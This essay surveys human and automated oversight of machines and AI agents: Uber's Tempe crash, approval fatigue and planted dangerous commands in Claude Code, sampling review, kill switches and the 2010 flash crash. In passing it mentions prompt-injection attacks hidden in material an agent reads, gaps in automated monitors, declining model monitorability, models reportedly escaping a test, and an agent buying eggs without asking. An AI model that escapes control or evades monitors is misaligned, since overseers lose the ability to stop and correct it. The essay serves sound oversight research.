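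The reply works against the strongest version of the objection, that nobody should use a system without understanding it, because testing can establish a failure rate for an opaque system just as it can for a transparent one. But drug trials provide good evidence because the tablet in the pharmacy has the same composition as the tablet in the trial, and because a tablet cannot behave differently when someone is watching. A model that its developer updates every few months does not meet the first condition. Test results from before an update justify cautious optimism about the new version, but they do not measure its failure rate. Even if the model stays the same, new instructions, tools or stored memories can change what the agent does.

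A company that does not need a very low failure rate can often deal with updates by asking the developer to keep a tested version available and repeating the tests before moving to a new one. Showing that an invoice agent makes fewer than 1 wrong payment in 1,000 takes 3,000 trials without an error, which a company might manage for each version. If the bank also caps every payment at $5,000, the expected loss is at most about $5 per payment. The cap makes a modest failure rate tolerable, much as a cap does for a trading program whose failure rate nobody knows. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 trials, which the company could not repeat so easily, and an agent that keeps learning from its work may change before the trials are over.

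A model that can recognise tests is more like an accountant than like aspirin. Accountants also know when somebody is assessing them, so firms audit their books without warning and extend their responsibilities slowly. But employers know from long experience roughly how people behave when unobserved, and they have much less experience with AI models. An accountant is also one person, while a company may run thousands of copies of one model, which can all make the same mistake on the same day. Unannounced audits are still useful for agents, but they find a mistake only after the agent has made it. A company can accept that for a $5,000 payment but not for the deletion of its only customer database.

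## People as monitors

A company that cannot fully predict what an agent will do can still have someone watch it and step in when it goes wrong. The argument from existing automation relies on this arrangement, but psychologists, who have studied monitoring since the 1940s, have found that people do it badly when little happens.

### The work that automation leaves

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described how automation changes the work of plant operators. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate everything they can. The operators keep the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate, and must also watch the automatic system and take over if it fails.

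Operators need practice to take over from an automatic controller. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few small adjustments, but a novice overcorrects. When controlling the level in a tank, for example, a novice might open the valve too far, see the level overshoot, and then close it too far. Experienced operators lose their skill if they do not use it, and a controller that makes all the routine adjustments gives them no chance to practise. They take over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than usual.

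Monitors also have to work out what is wrong. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a process by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who responds to an alarm has to act without that preparation. The automatic system may also have hidden the fault. If a tank starts to leak, its controller opens the inlet valve a little further and the level stays near 2 metres. The leak can grow for hours while the reading looks normal, until the valve is fully open and the level suddenly falls.

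A company installs a computer because it makes some decisions faster or better than a person, and then asks a person to check those decisions. The operator cannot repeat the calculations in real time, so they can only judge whether the results look acceptable. It is unclear why human judgement should be good enough to overrule the decisions if it was not good enough to make them. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. That seems too strong for work that is easier to check than to do, such as sorting a list or writing code that has to pass a test. It applies better to decisions that nobody can check without redoing the work.

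Bainbridge proposes several remedies, which are expensive. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator, although a simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should shut down automatically. If a failure would develop within seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. The most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

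### Fading attention and misplaced trust

Vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's ability to notice rare signals the longer they watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it by asking people to watch a pointer that moved round a dial in equal steps and respond to its occasional double steps. Citing his work, Bainbridge writes that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can detect the signals instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Some managers make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in.

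Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Nanda Min Htin cites a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire. All of them followed it away from a clearly marked exit, including those who had already seen it malfunction. A monitor with this bias may let a mistake through even when fully alert.

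Htin also describes the crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 in Indonesia in 2021. The automatic throttle malfunctioned, and the pilots did not check the engine instruments for several minutes. When the autopilot disengaged, they failed to recover from the dive that followed. They had to take over an aircraft in an unusual state after doing little of the flying, much as Bainbridge had described.

### Tempe, Arizona, 18 March 2018

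An Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates American transport accidents, reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera that faced the operator.

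Uber had fitted a Volvo with its own automated driving system. The operator in the driver's seat had to watch the road, keep her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She could disengage the system at any moment by steering, braking or accelerating. Because she oversaw the car's actions rather than approving them in advance, she was not a human in the loop in the strict sense.

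| Seconds before impact | What the driving system did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Drove at about 44 mph | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian by radar, but classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Changed the classification repeatedly between vehicle, "other" and bicycle; predicted no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Found an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around it | Still looking down |
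| 1.2 | Found a bicycle in its path and no room to steer around it; held back braking for one second, without an alert | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back braking | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged | Turned the steering wheel |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

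The system detected the pedestrian in time but did not predict where she was going. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it had no record of her moving across the road. Its designers had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

Uber's engineers deliberately built in the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the system held back hard braking while it checked the danger or the operator took over. If braking within the system's limit still could not prevent a collision after the delay, the system would not brake hard to reduce the impact. The engineers were therefore relying on the operator in an emergency, but the system did not warn her when the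 delay began. Its tablet showed the route and the car's movement, and nothing alerted her that the system had failed for four seconds to classify the object ahead consistently.

To prevent the crash, the operator had to see the pedestrian herself, as an ordinary driver would, but without the task of driving to keep her attention on the road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. Responding in time was therefore possible, but keeping an operator ready to do so throughout every shift is much harder.

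The operator streamed a television show on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. Htin presents this as vigilance decrement, but the timing does not fit very well. The show started a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention had not simply worn out during the drive. The NTSB's term, automation complacency, fits better. It means checking a system too little, usually because it seldom fails. She had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving.

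Uber had removed other protections. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency brake, but Uber switched these off while its own system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its emergency brake avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car. It had cameras that could show whether operators were using their phones, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Even so, such checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year.

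The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two operators in each car, left the Volvo's automatic emergency braking on as a separate safety system, and stopped holding back its own system's braking. If an operator looked away for several seconds, a new camera system alerted the operator and reported to a supervisor.

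The NTSB also noted that people are worse at detecting failures when a system seldom fails. A more reliable machine can still be safer overall. Suppose a machine fails 100 times a year and its monitor catches 80 failures, so 20 get through. If a better machine fails only 10 times and its complacent monitor catches 2, 8 get through. The second arrangement is safer, but almost all of its safety comes from the machine rather than the monitor.

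### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents provide much larger samples than car crashes do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user by default to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users can also let the agent proceed without asking. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times accepted every action automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. By their 750th session, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic infers that people switch from approving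 each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

The interruptions show that many users watch the agent, but not that they would catch something dangerous. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction, which accounted for 32 per cent of interruptions. In another 17 per cent, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also have taken on harder tasks, which need more correction.

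In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 97 per cent of Claude Code's requests. A careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless, so a better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who refuses it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes such a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did not run anything harmful. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

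Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which software decides whether to block an action. It blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. The overlap between the two is also informative:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Adding the tester to auto mode would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. The testers refused only about 5 per cent of the commands that auto mode allowed, compared with 13.6 per cent of all commands. A company that multiplied the two miss rates, as plant engineers do for independent layers, would expect about 100 commands to pass both checks, and 110 did. The estimate was close, but its accuracy made little difference because the testers stopped so few commands.

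Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results when it made auto mode the default for most plans, so it had an interest in the outcome. Paid testers may also have been less careful than people working on their own company's systems. In a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safe. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims and notes that auto mode still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands.

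### The time that review takes

Even a reviewer who never lost concentration would run out of time. If *N* agents each take *a* actions an hour, and a person needs *s* seconds to review one action, the hours of review needed for each hour of work are

*N × a × s / 3,600*

If ten agents each take 200 actions an hour and each action takes 30 seconds to review, a company would need 17 people reviewing without a break to keep up. Even a single agent would take more actions than one person could review.

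In September 2026 Anthropic reported running roughly 30,000 agents at once on a single internal platform. If those agents each took 200 actions an hour, reviewing everything they did would take 50,000 people working at once. The real rate may be quite different, but a team of ten could review everything only if the rate were 5,000 times lower.

People already review less of an agent's work as tasks become more complex. Anthropic used Claude to estimate whether a person was involved in individual actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. It found some human involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. One likely reason for the drop is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

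### Reviewing fewer actions

One answer is to review a sample. If a person checks 1 action in 100, chosen at random, the ten agents need only 10 minutes of review an hour. If an agent makes the same mistake *k* times, the chance that at least one instance falls into the sample is

*1 − 0.99ᵏ*

A reviewer who checks a random 1 per cent of an agent's actions has a 95 per cent chance of seeing a mistake at least once if the agent makes it 300 times, but only a 1 per cent chance if the agent makes it once. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover that an invoice agent regularly pays the wrong tax, but a very poor way to stop it from deleting a database. The reviewer also usually sees an action only after it has happened.

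A company can instead send every risky or irreversible action to a person and let the rest proceed. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions in its sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the ten agents would produce 16 irreversible actions an hour, and one person could review them all at three minutes each. A fleet of 30,000 agents would produce 48,000 an hour and need 400 reviewers even at 30 seconds each. This approach therefore works much better for a small fleet than for a very large one.

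Someone or something has to pick out those actions, and agents do some of this themselves. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but Anthropic warns that it may not stop at the right moments. OpenAI's Operator bought eggs without asking because it failed to recognise that it should stop. A fixed rule, such as holding every payment to a new supplier, is more dependable where a company can write one. The company also has to keep the number of requests low, or reviewers will dismiss them unread, as Citigroup's trader did with hundreds of warnings.

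When there are few enough cases, a company can also make reviewers think before they see the machine's answer. Htin describes a judge who must enter reasons for a sentence before seeing a computer's risk score, and then reconcile the two if they differ. This guards against automation bias because the judge has already formed a view. An accounts clerk could look up a supplier's bank details before seeing the ones the agent proposes to use. Either procedure takes far longer than clicking "approve", so a company could not apply it to 2,000 actions an hour.

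Planted requests could help keep reviewers alert and measure how alert they are. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often for this purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. Some airport X-ray machines avoid that problem by adding images of weapons to the pictures of real bags and showing the screener afterwards which images were tests.

The remaining option is to have software monitor the agents, as auto mode does. It works at the agents' speed, and in Anthropic's test it performed as well late in a session as early on. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 720 attacks that hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read, and none succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. Willison doubts that such a check could catch every case. For instance, a software package might include plausible instructions for running its tests, one of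 which downloads a second package that steals data. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, rather than rely on monitoring. Bainbridge's question about who notices when an alarm fails also applies to automated monitors. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the monitorability of its models, or how easily a monitor can detect what they are doing, had declined.

### What the law expects

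The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the developer must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also names automation bias as something overseers must be able to stay aware of. It does not generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

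These duties do not apply yet. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Many agents will also fall outside these rules. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or if its maker intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that pays a company's invoices would probably not qualify. The paper argues that the Act's oversight rules suit agents poorly even where they apply, because people build agents to work largely on their own.

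A proposed Californian law goes further and would, according to Htin, require people to monitor AI in critical infrastructure in real time and approve its actions before it carries them out. Narayanan and Kapoor reject requiring approval for every action as an extreme and often hollow form of oversight, and Anthropic's test with planted commands supports them. Their objection applies less to Article 14, which allows the audits, automatic halts and occasional intervention they recommend.

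Htin criticizes such laws for requiring a person to be present without ensuring that the person can do the job. The operator may then take the blame for a badly designed system. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide, while Uber settled with the victim's family. The criticism is a little unfair as a description of Article 14, which does cover what overseers must be able to understand and do. But the article sets no minimum for how often they must notice a fault.

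Anthropic wants regulators to ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene effectively, rather than require them to approve every action. Such a rule would suit a company that sells agents, but Anthropic's data on approvals give it a reasonable case. The rule's value depends largely on how regulators judge "effectively". The Tempe operator had a clear view of the road and working controls, and Uber's rules told her to keep her hands and foot close to them. An inspector who checked only those things would have passed the arrangement. A regulator could learn more by asking companies to plant faults, as Anthropic did, and report how many their overseers catch.

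## Circuit breakers and kill switches

Financial markets have two ways to stop a machine that is doing harm. A circuit breaker automatically halts trading, often across a whole market, when a measurement crosses a threshold. A kill switch is a command that halts one system or one firm. People who want similar devices for AI often point to markets, where halts have a mixed record. In the crash of 6 May 2010, a five-second halt ended the fall in one market, while pauses at many separate firms left another short of buyers.

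### The flash crash

Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces much of their summary.

Share prices were already falling that day on news of the European debt crisis, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual-fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. E-Minis are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed, and it finished in 20 minutes. For an earlier sale on this scale, the company had combined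 manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

High-frequency traders probably bought many of the first contracts. These firms' programs trade very often but rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts at once, so they soon began selling too. With too few other buyers, they passed contracts rapidly among themselves. Over about 15 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, roughly half the total volume, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

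The sell program responded to the extra volume by selling faster. A simple model with invented figures shows how this can get out of hand. Suppose other business comes to *V* contracts a minute, and each contract that the program sells changes hands *m* times within the minute, counting the first sale. If the program sells *s* contracts in one minute, then in the next it sells

*s′ = 0.09 × (V + m·s)*

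With *V* at 20,000, sales settle at about 2,000 contracts a minute if nobody resells them, and at about 3,900 if each contract changes hands six times. If each changes hands twelve times, 0.09 × *m* is greater than 1, so sales keep growing until something else stops them. The tank controller also responds to the results of its own actions, but its feedback reduces an error, while the feedback in these sales enlarges one.

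The E-Mini's price fell by about 3 per cent in the four minutes to 2:45. Soon afterwards, orders waiting to buy were at less than 1 per cent of their level that morning. Duffy (2010), executive chairman of the exchange's operator, CME Group, told a Senate committee that the price then dropped 12.75 points, or about 1.2 per cent, in roughly half a second. According to a comment filed with the SEC, the last 6 of those points took 5 milliseconds and came from stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, so one drop can set off the next.

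At 2:45:28 an automatic function at the exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Some of the selling pressure eased, buyers came back, and when trading resumed the price steadied and began to recover. The pause worked by giving other traders time to place orders. It did not stop the program that had started the heavy selling, which kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising. No person could have called the pause in the half-second before it began.

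### Pauses that drove buyers away

Shares went through a second crisis at about the same time. Many of the firms that normally offer to buy and sell shares had their own pauses, which stopped their trading programs when prices moved too far. The sudden fall triggered these pauses at many firms at once. Staff then had to work out whether their price data were wrong, how close they were to their loss limits, and whether exchanges might later cancel the day's trades. Some firms returned with less generous offers and others stayed out. A few switched to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold, so they could follow only some of their usual stocks.

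Investors who had asked to sell at any available price then met "stub quotes", absurd prices, as low as a cent a share, that firms post only because they must quote some price at all times. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 prices. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Over 98 per cent of the shares traded changed hands within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price, and by about 3:00 most prices had recovered. After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel the trades made at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 price.

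Each firm's pause was a sensible precaution against buying shares on data that might be false. The market barely changes when one firm pauses, but when most pause together, few buyers are left. The fund company's program followed its volume rule, the fast traders' programs kept their holdings small, and the pauses took effect at the thresholds the firms had set. Every firm could have stopped its own program, but none could control the price that resulted from all the programs trading together. In *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit".

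In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with placing large E-Mini sell orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year. His orders may have helped to deter buyers, but they cannot explain the whole crash, because he had switched off the program that placed them shortly before the steepest part of the fall. The general lesson still holds, because the fast traders and the firms that paused were not part of his scheme.

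### Halts, bands and a cancel button

American markets already had a circuit breaker for all shares, which regulators introduced after the crash of 1987, but it did not trigger in May 2010. Schapiro (2010), who chaired the SEC, told the Senate that the Dow Jones index fell at most 9.16 per cent below the previous day's close. The first threshold was about 10 per cent, and even a fall of that size would not have caused a halt so late in the afternoon.

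In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial of circuit breakers for individual shares. If a share's price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, trading in it paused for five minutes. A single mistaken trade could trigger a pause, which came only after the trade had happened. In 2013 the exchanges began replacing these circuit breakers with a system called limit up-limit down, which prevents trades outside a moving band around the average price of the previous five minutes. For most of the day, the band for a large company's shares is 5 per cent in each direction. If the average is $40, nobody can trade below $38 or above $42. If the cheapest shares on offer stay at $38 for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the company pauses trading for five minutes. Because the band follows the average, a share can still lose most of its value, though not in half a second.

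Regulators also lowered the thresholds for halting all shares, which now depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7 per cent | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13 per cent | Trading stops for another 15 minutes, with the same exception |
| 20 per cent | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

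A repeat of the May 2010 crash would reach the first of these levels. The market reached that level four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, but never reached the second.

A badly chosen threshold can make a market fall worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and ended it for the day after a 7 per cent fall. After the first halt, investors knew they might soon be unable to sell, and many apparently rushed to sell while they could. On 7 January trading ended for the day less than half an hour after it began, and regulators suspended the system that evening, in its first week.

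Under RTS 6, a European regulation that has applied since January 2018, an investment firm that trades by algorithm must have its own "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders at every trading venue it uses. The firm must know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order, and its monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Its compliance staff must either hold the switch themselves or be able at all times to reach someone who does.

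The regulation does not set a loss or price at which a firm must use the switch, so a person still has to decide when to use it. The switch also cancels only unfilled orders. It could have kept Knight Capital's losses from growing, but Knight would still have owned the shares it had already bought by mistake. And if many firms used their switches in the same minute, they would withdraw their offers to buy, as the paused firms did in 2010.

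### When many agents trade alike

Language-model agents could make sudden falls more likely if they tend to react in the same way. In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave in June as a deputy governor of the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She argued that similar reactions among agents could amplify price swings when markets are already under stress. Regulators would then need to ask whether the financial system as a whole can observe and contain the agents' behaviour, as well as whether each firm uses its models well. She suggested studying whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a crash. She also thought it unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for everything agents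 do.

Similarity between agents makes mass selling more likely. Suppose 20 firms each use an agent with a 5 per cent chance of selling on a certain kind of news. If the agents decide independently, one sells on average, and the chance that five or more sell is about 1 in 400. If all 20 copy the judgement of one model, the average is still one, but the chance that all 20 sell together is 5 per cent. A regulator who examined only one firm would see the same agent in both cases.

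Whether language models will behave this way is uncertain. Anand and colleagues found that identical models disagreed about leaving an investment fund, so running the same model does not guarantee the same decision. To provide more evidence, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, launched *Project Logos* (2026) in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The researchers are building a simulated market to compare asset managers that follow fixed rules with others that are language models, and to learn under controlled conditions what makes decisions more or less alike. The project's BIS poster also lists tests of what happens under stress and of ways to intervene. There were no results when the project began, and a simulation of portfolio managers may provide little evidence about trading that takes milliseconds.

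Unlike a general halt, a stop for AI traders alone would let everyone else keep trading. But an exchange would have to know which orders came from AI. The duty under RTS 6 to identify the algorithm behind each order would help, although many firms will combine a language model with ordinary code. If AI agents did much of the buying as well as the selling, removing them all at once might recreate the shortage of buyers.

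Experts who advise British regulators have a broader worry about such switches. The AI Consortium, a group from banks, technology companies and universities, meets under the joint chairmanship of the Bank of England and the FCA. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, some members asked whether a kill switch might disrupt critical functions. Their example was a switch that shuts off a system and, in doing so, impedes payments across the financial system. Members also thought that agents might act too fast for a firm to pass a problem up to someone who could authorise a stop. Some questioned whether AI really poses new dangers compared with older trading algorithms. (The minutes record members' own views, which are not Bank policy.)

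At its June meeting, the group distinguished trouble that spreads quickly from trouble that spreads slowly. According to the Bank of England minutes, the failure of a shared AI provider could affect many firms within minutes, and everyone would know. Errors shared by many firms might build up gradually and show only when someone compares the firms. A circuit breaker suits the fast kind because something measurable changes suddenly, but the slow kind may never trip a threshold.

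### What a stop needs

A stop can succeed only if someone has decided in advance what should trigger it, and if some person or device has the right to carry it out. It must act before too much harm is done, leave things in a safe state, and allow people to undo the harm that came before it. These conditions are easier to meet in some places than in others:

| | Stock exchange | Payment service | Agent changing a database |
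|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A price fall that anyone can measure | Duplicates or unusual totals; a fraud may look normal | Number of records changed; a wrong change may look like a right one |
| Who may stop it | The exchange, under published rules | The operator, though other banks depend on it | Whoever controls the agent's account, if they are watching |
| Speed needed | Milliseconds to minutes | Seconds, where payments are instant | Seconds, since one command can delete a table |
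| Safe state | Closed, for hours or days | Closed, for a few hours at most | Depends on the order of the steps |
| Undoing the harm | Cancel trades under set rules | Ask recipients to return the money | Restore a copy, if the changes stayed inside the database |

Speed often depends on whether people are willing to stop a machine before they know what is wrong with it. Suppose an alarm is real with probability *p*, a real fault costs *D* a minute, and staff need *T* minutes to investigate. If an unnecessary halt costs *H*, it is cheaper on average to stop first whenever

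*p × D × T > (1 − p) × H*

If an alarm is real one time in ten, a fault costs $1 million a minute and an investigation lasts ten minutes, waiting for the investigation costs $1 million on average. A trading firm that would lose $200,000 from a needless halt should therefore halt before investigating. A payment service whose users would lose $5 million from a needless halt should investigate first, or find a better alarm. Staff may not follow this reasoning if their managers blame them for every false alarm, so the firm needs to set the rule beforehand.

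An exchange is comparatively easy to stop, because a pause does not damage shares and exchanges close every night anyway. Undoing trades is harder. In May 2010 the 60 per cent cut-off meant that someone who sold a $50 share for $19 got the sale cancelled, while someone who sold it for $21 did not. Cancellation can also hurt the buyer. A firm that bought at $19 and resold at $45 could have the purchase cancelled but still be bound by the sale, and would then have to find another share to deliver. Fear of this was one reason firms stopped buying during the crash. The SEC later approved clearer rules for cancelling trades, and price bands prevent most trades that would need cancelling.

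### A halted payment service

People depend more on payments than on being able to trade shares on a particular afternoon. A shop without card payments may manage with cash for a while, but an employee whose wages do not arrive may miss the rent. On 20 October 2014 a technical fault stopped the Bank of England's system for large payments between banks for about nine hours, and many people buying houses that day had to wait. The Bank kept the system open until the evening and settled the delayed payments before the day ended. The stop was bearable because the payments could wait in a queue for a few hours, but a stop of several days would probably not have been.

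A halt can also leave individual payments half finished. If the service stops after taking £800 from a tenant's account but before adding it to the landlord's, neither of them has the money. Payment systems record each stage so that they can finish the payment or return it after a restart. Once an instant payment has arrived, however, the operator cannot reverse it on its own. The sender's bank has to ask for the money back, and a fraudster will usually have moved it by then.

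If a system cannot be stopped safely, a substitute can take over its work. Breeden asks whether banks need arrangements for one institution to take over another's basic functions during a disruption, and mentions Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme of 2022 as a template. She was thinking mainly of cyber attacks, but the same arrangement would make it less disruptive to switch off a faulty AI system at one bank, provided that the substitute did not run on the same AI model.

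### An agent halfway through a job

Suppose a company asks an agent to move the bank details of its 10,000 suppliers from an old database table to a new one. The agent copies one supplier's details, deletes the old entry and goes on to the next. After 6,000 suppliers, someone sees an error and stops the agent. The stop works as intended, but it leaves the company with no program that can pay every supplier. The old payment program reads only the old table, which now holds the remaining 4,000 suppliers, and the new program reads only the new table, which holds the 6,000 already moved.

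Databases have an old solution to this problem, the transaction. A program groups changes together, and the database applies either all of them or none. If the agent makes its 10,000 changes in one transaction and someone stops it at 6,000, the database goes back to its original condition. But a long transaction can hold up other users, so programmers often prefer to reorder the steps. The agent could copy all 10,000 entries first and delete nothing. A person or program would then check the new table, and the company would switch payments over in a single step. Until that step, anyone can stop the agent and the old program will still work.

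The agent must either choose to follow that order or be unable to do otherwise. A company could enforce the order by letting the agent read the old table and write to the new one, but not delete anything. These permissions then create the safe state that the off-switch depends on.

None of this helps with effects outside the database. If the agent wrote to each supplier to confirm the change, restoring the database would leave 6,000 suppliers with a message that is no longer true. The company would have to send a correction, which would repair only some of the damage. The company could avoid this by having the agent store its messages in a queue and releasing them only after the check.

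### Tiered breakers for agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose circuit breakers for large networks of agents. They argue that artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a network of specialised agents that hire one another, with no single system having all the abilities. They want such agents to work inside a controlled market, whose operator would watch for warning signs such as a sharp rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of the computing power, or agents creating new tools unusually fast.

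The response would grow with the danger. The operator might first raise the price of each transaction or limit how many requests certain agents can make. In a serious case, the operator would pause all non-essential activity in the system. A halt would automatically trigger an analysis of the problem, and normal work would resume once someone had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. Tomašev and colleagues also want overseers, including automated ones, to be able to stop single agents, and they call for procedures to safely restart an agent that was stopped unnecessarily.

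Having several levels makes false alarms less disruptive. If ordinary activity crosses a threshold by chance in one minute out of 10,000, the breaker trips about once a week. Halting the whole system that often would be intolerable, but hardly anyone would mind a few minutes of slower service. The operator can therefore set a low threshold for the mild response and save the full pause for readings that almost never occur by chance.

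Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that such tools will work well for agents. They argue that a kill switch triggered by certain events requires someone to anticipate and specify those events, which is often impossible when an agent works alone in new situations. Rolling back an agent's work requires a clearly defined safe state to return to, and some actions are irreversible. They criticise Article 14 of the AI Act for assuming that such a state is available when it calls for a "stop" button or similar procedure to halt a high-risk system safely. They add that companies using such systems have no clear duty to carry out the oversight measures the maker specifies.

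The objection about triggers is weaker than it looks, because a trigger can refer to an effect without naming its cause. A price band stops trades at $37 whether the reason is a typing error, a fraud or a war. A company could suspend an agent that changes more than 500 records in an hour without having to imagine why it might do so. A person can also press a stop button for a reason that nobody foresaw. But an effect must be measurable to serve as a trigger. An agent that replaces one supplier's bank details with a thief's stays well below the 500-record limit, and no count of transactions would reveal the change.

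Irreversible actions are the harder problem. Tomašev and colleagues' breakers can only limit how many take place before the halt, so a company also needs a check beforehand, such as approval by a person or a delay during which someone can cancel. Their scheme also depends on an operator who controls the market that the agents use, as an exchange controls trading in its contracts. Agents today work across many companies' websites and accounts, and no single operator could pause them all. To pause everything "non-essential", the operator would also need an agreed list of what is essential, and the AI Consortium's payment example raises the same issue.

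### Proposals for a legal kill switch

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to remain able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), an article on Lieu's website, the Department of Homeland Security could order them to take these steps after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. To become law, the bill must pass both houses of Congress and be signed by the president, or receive enough votes to override a veto.

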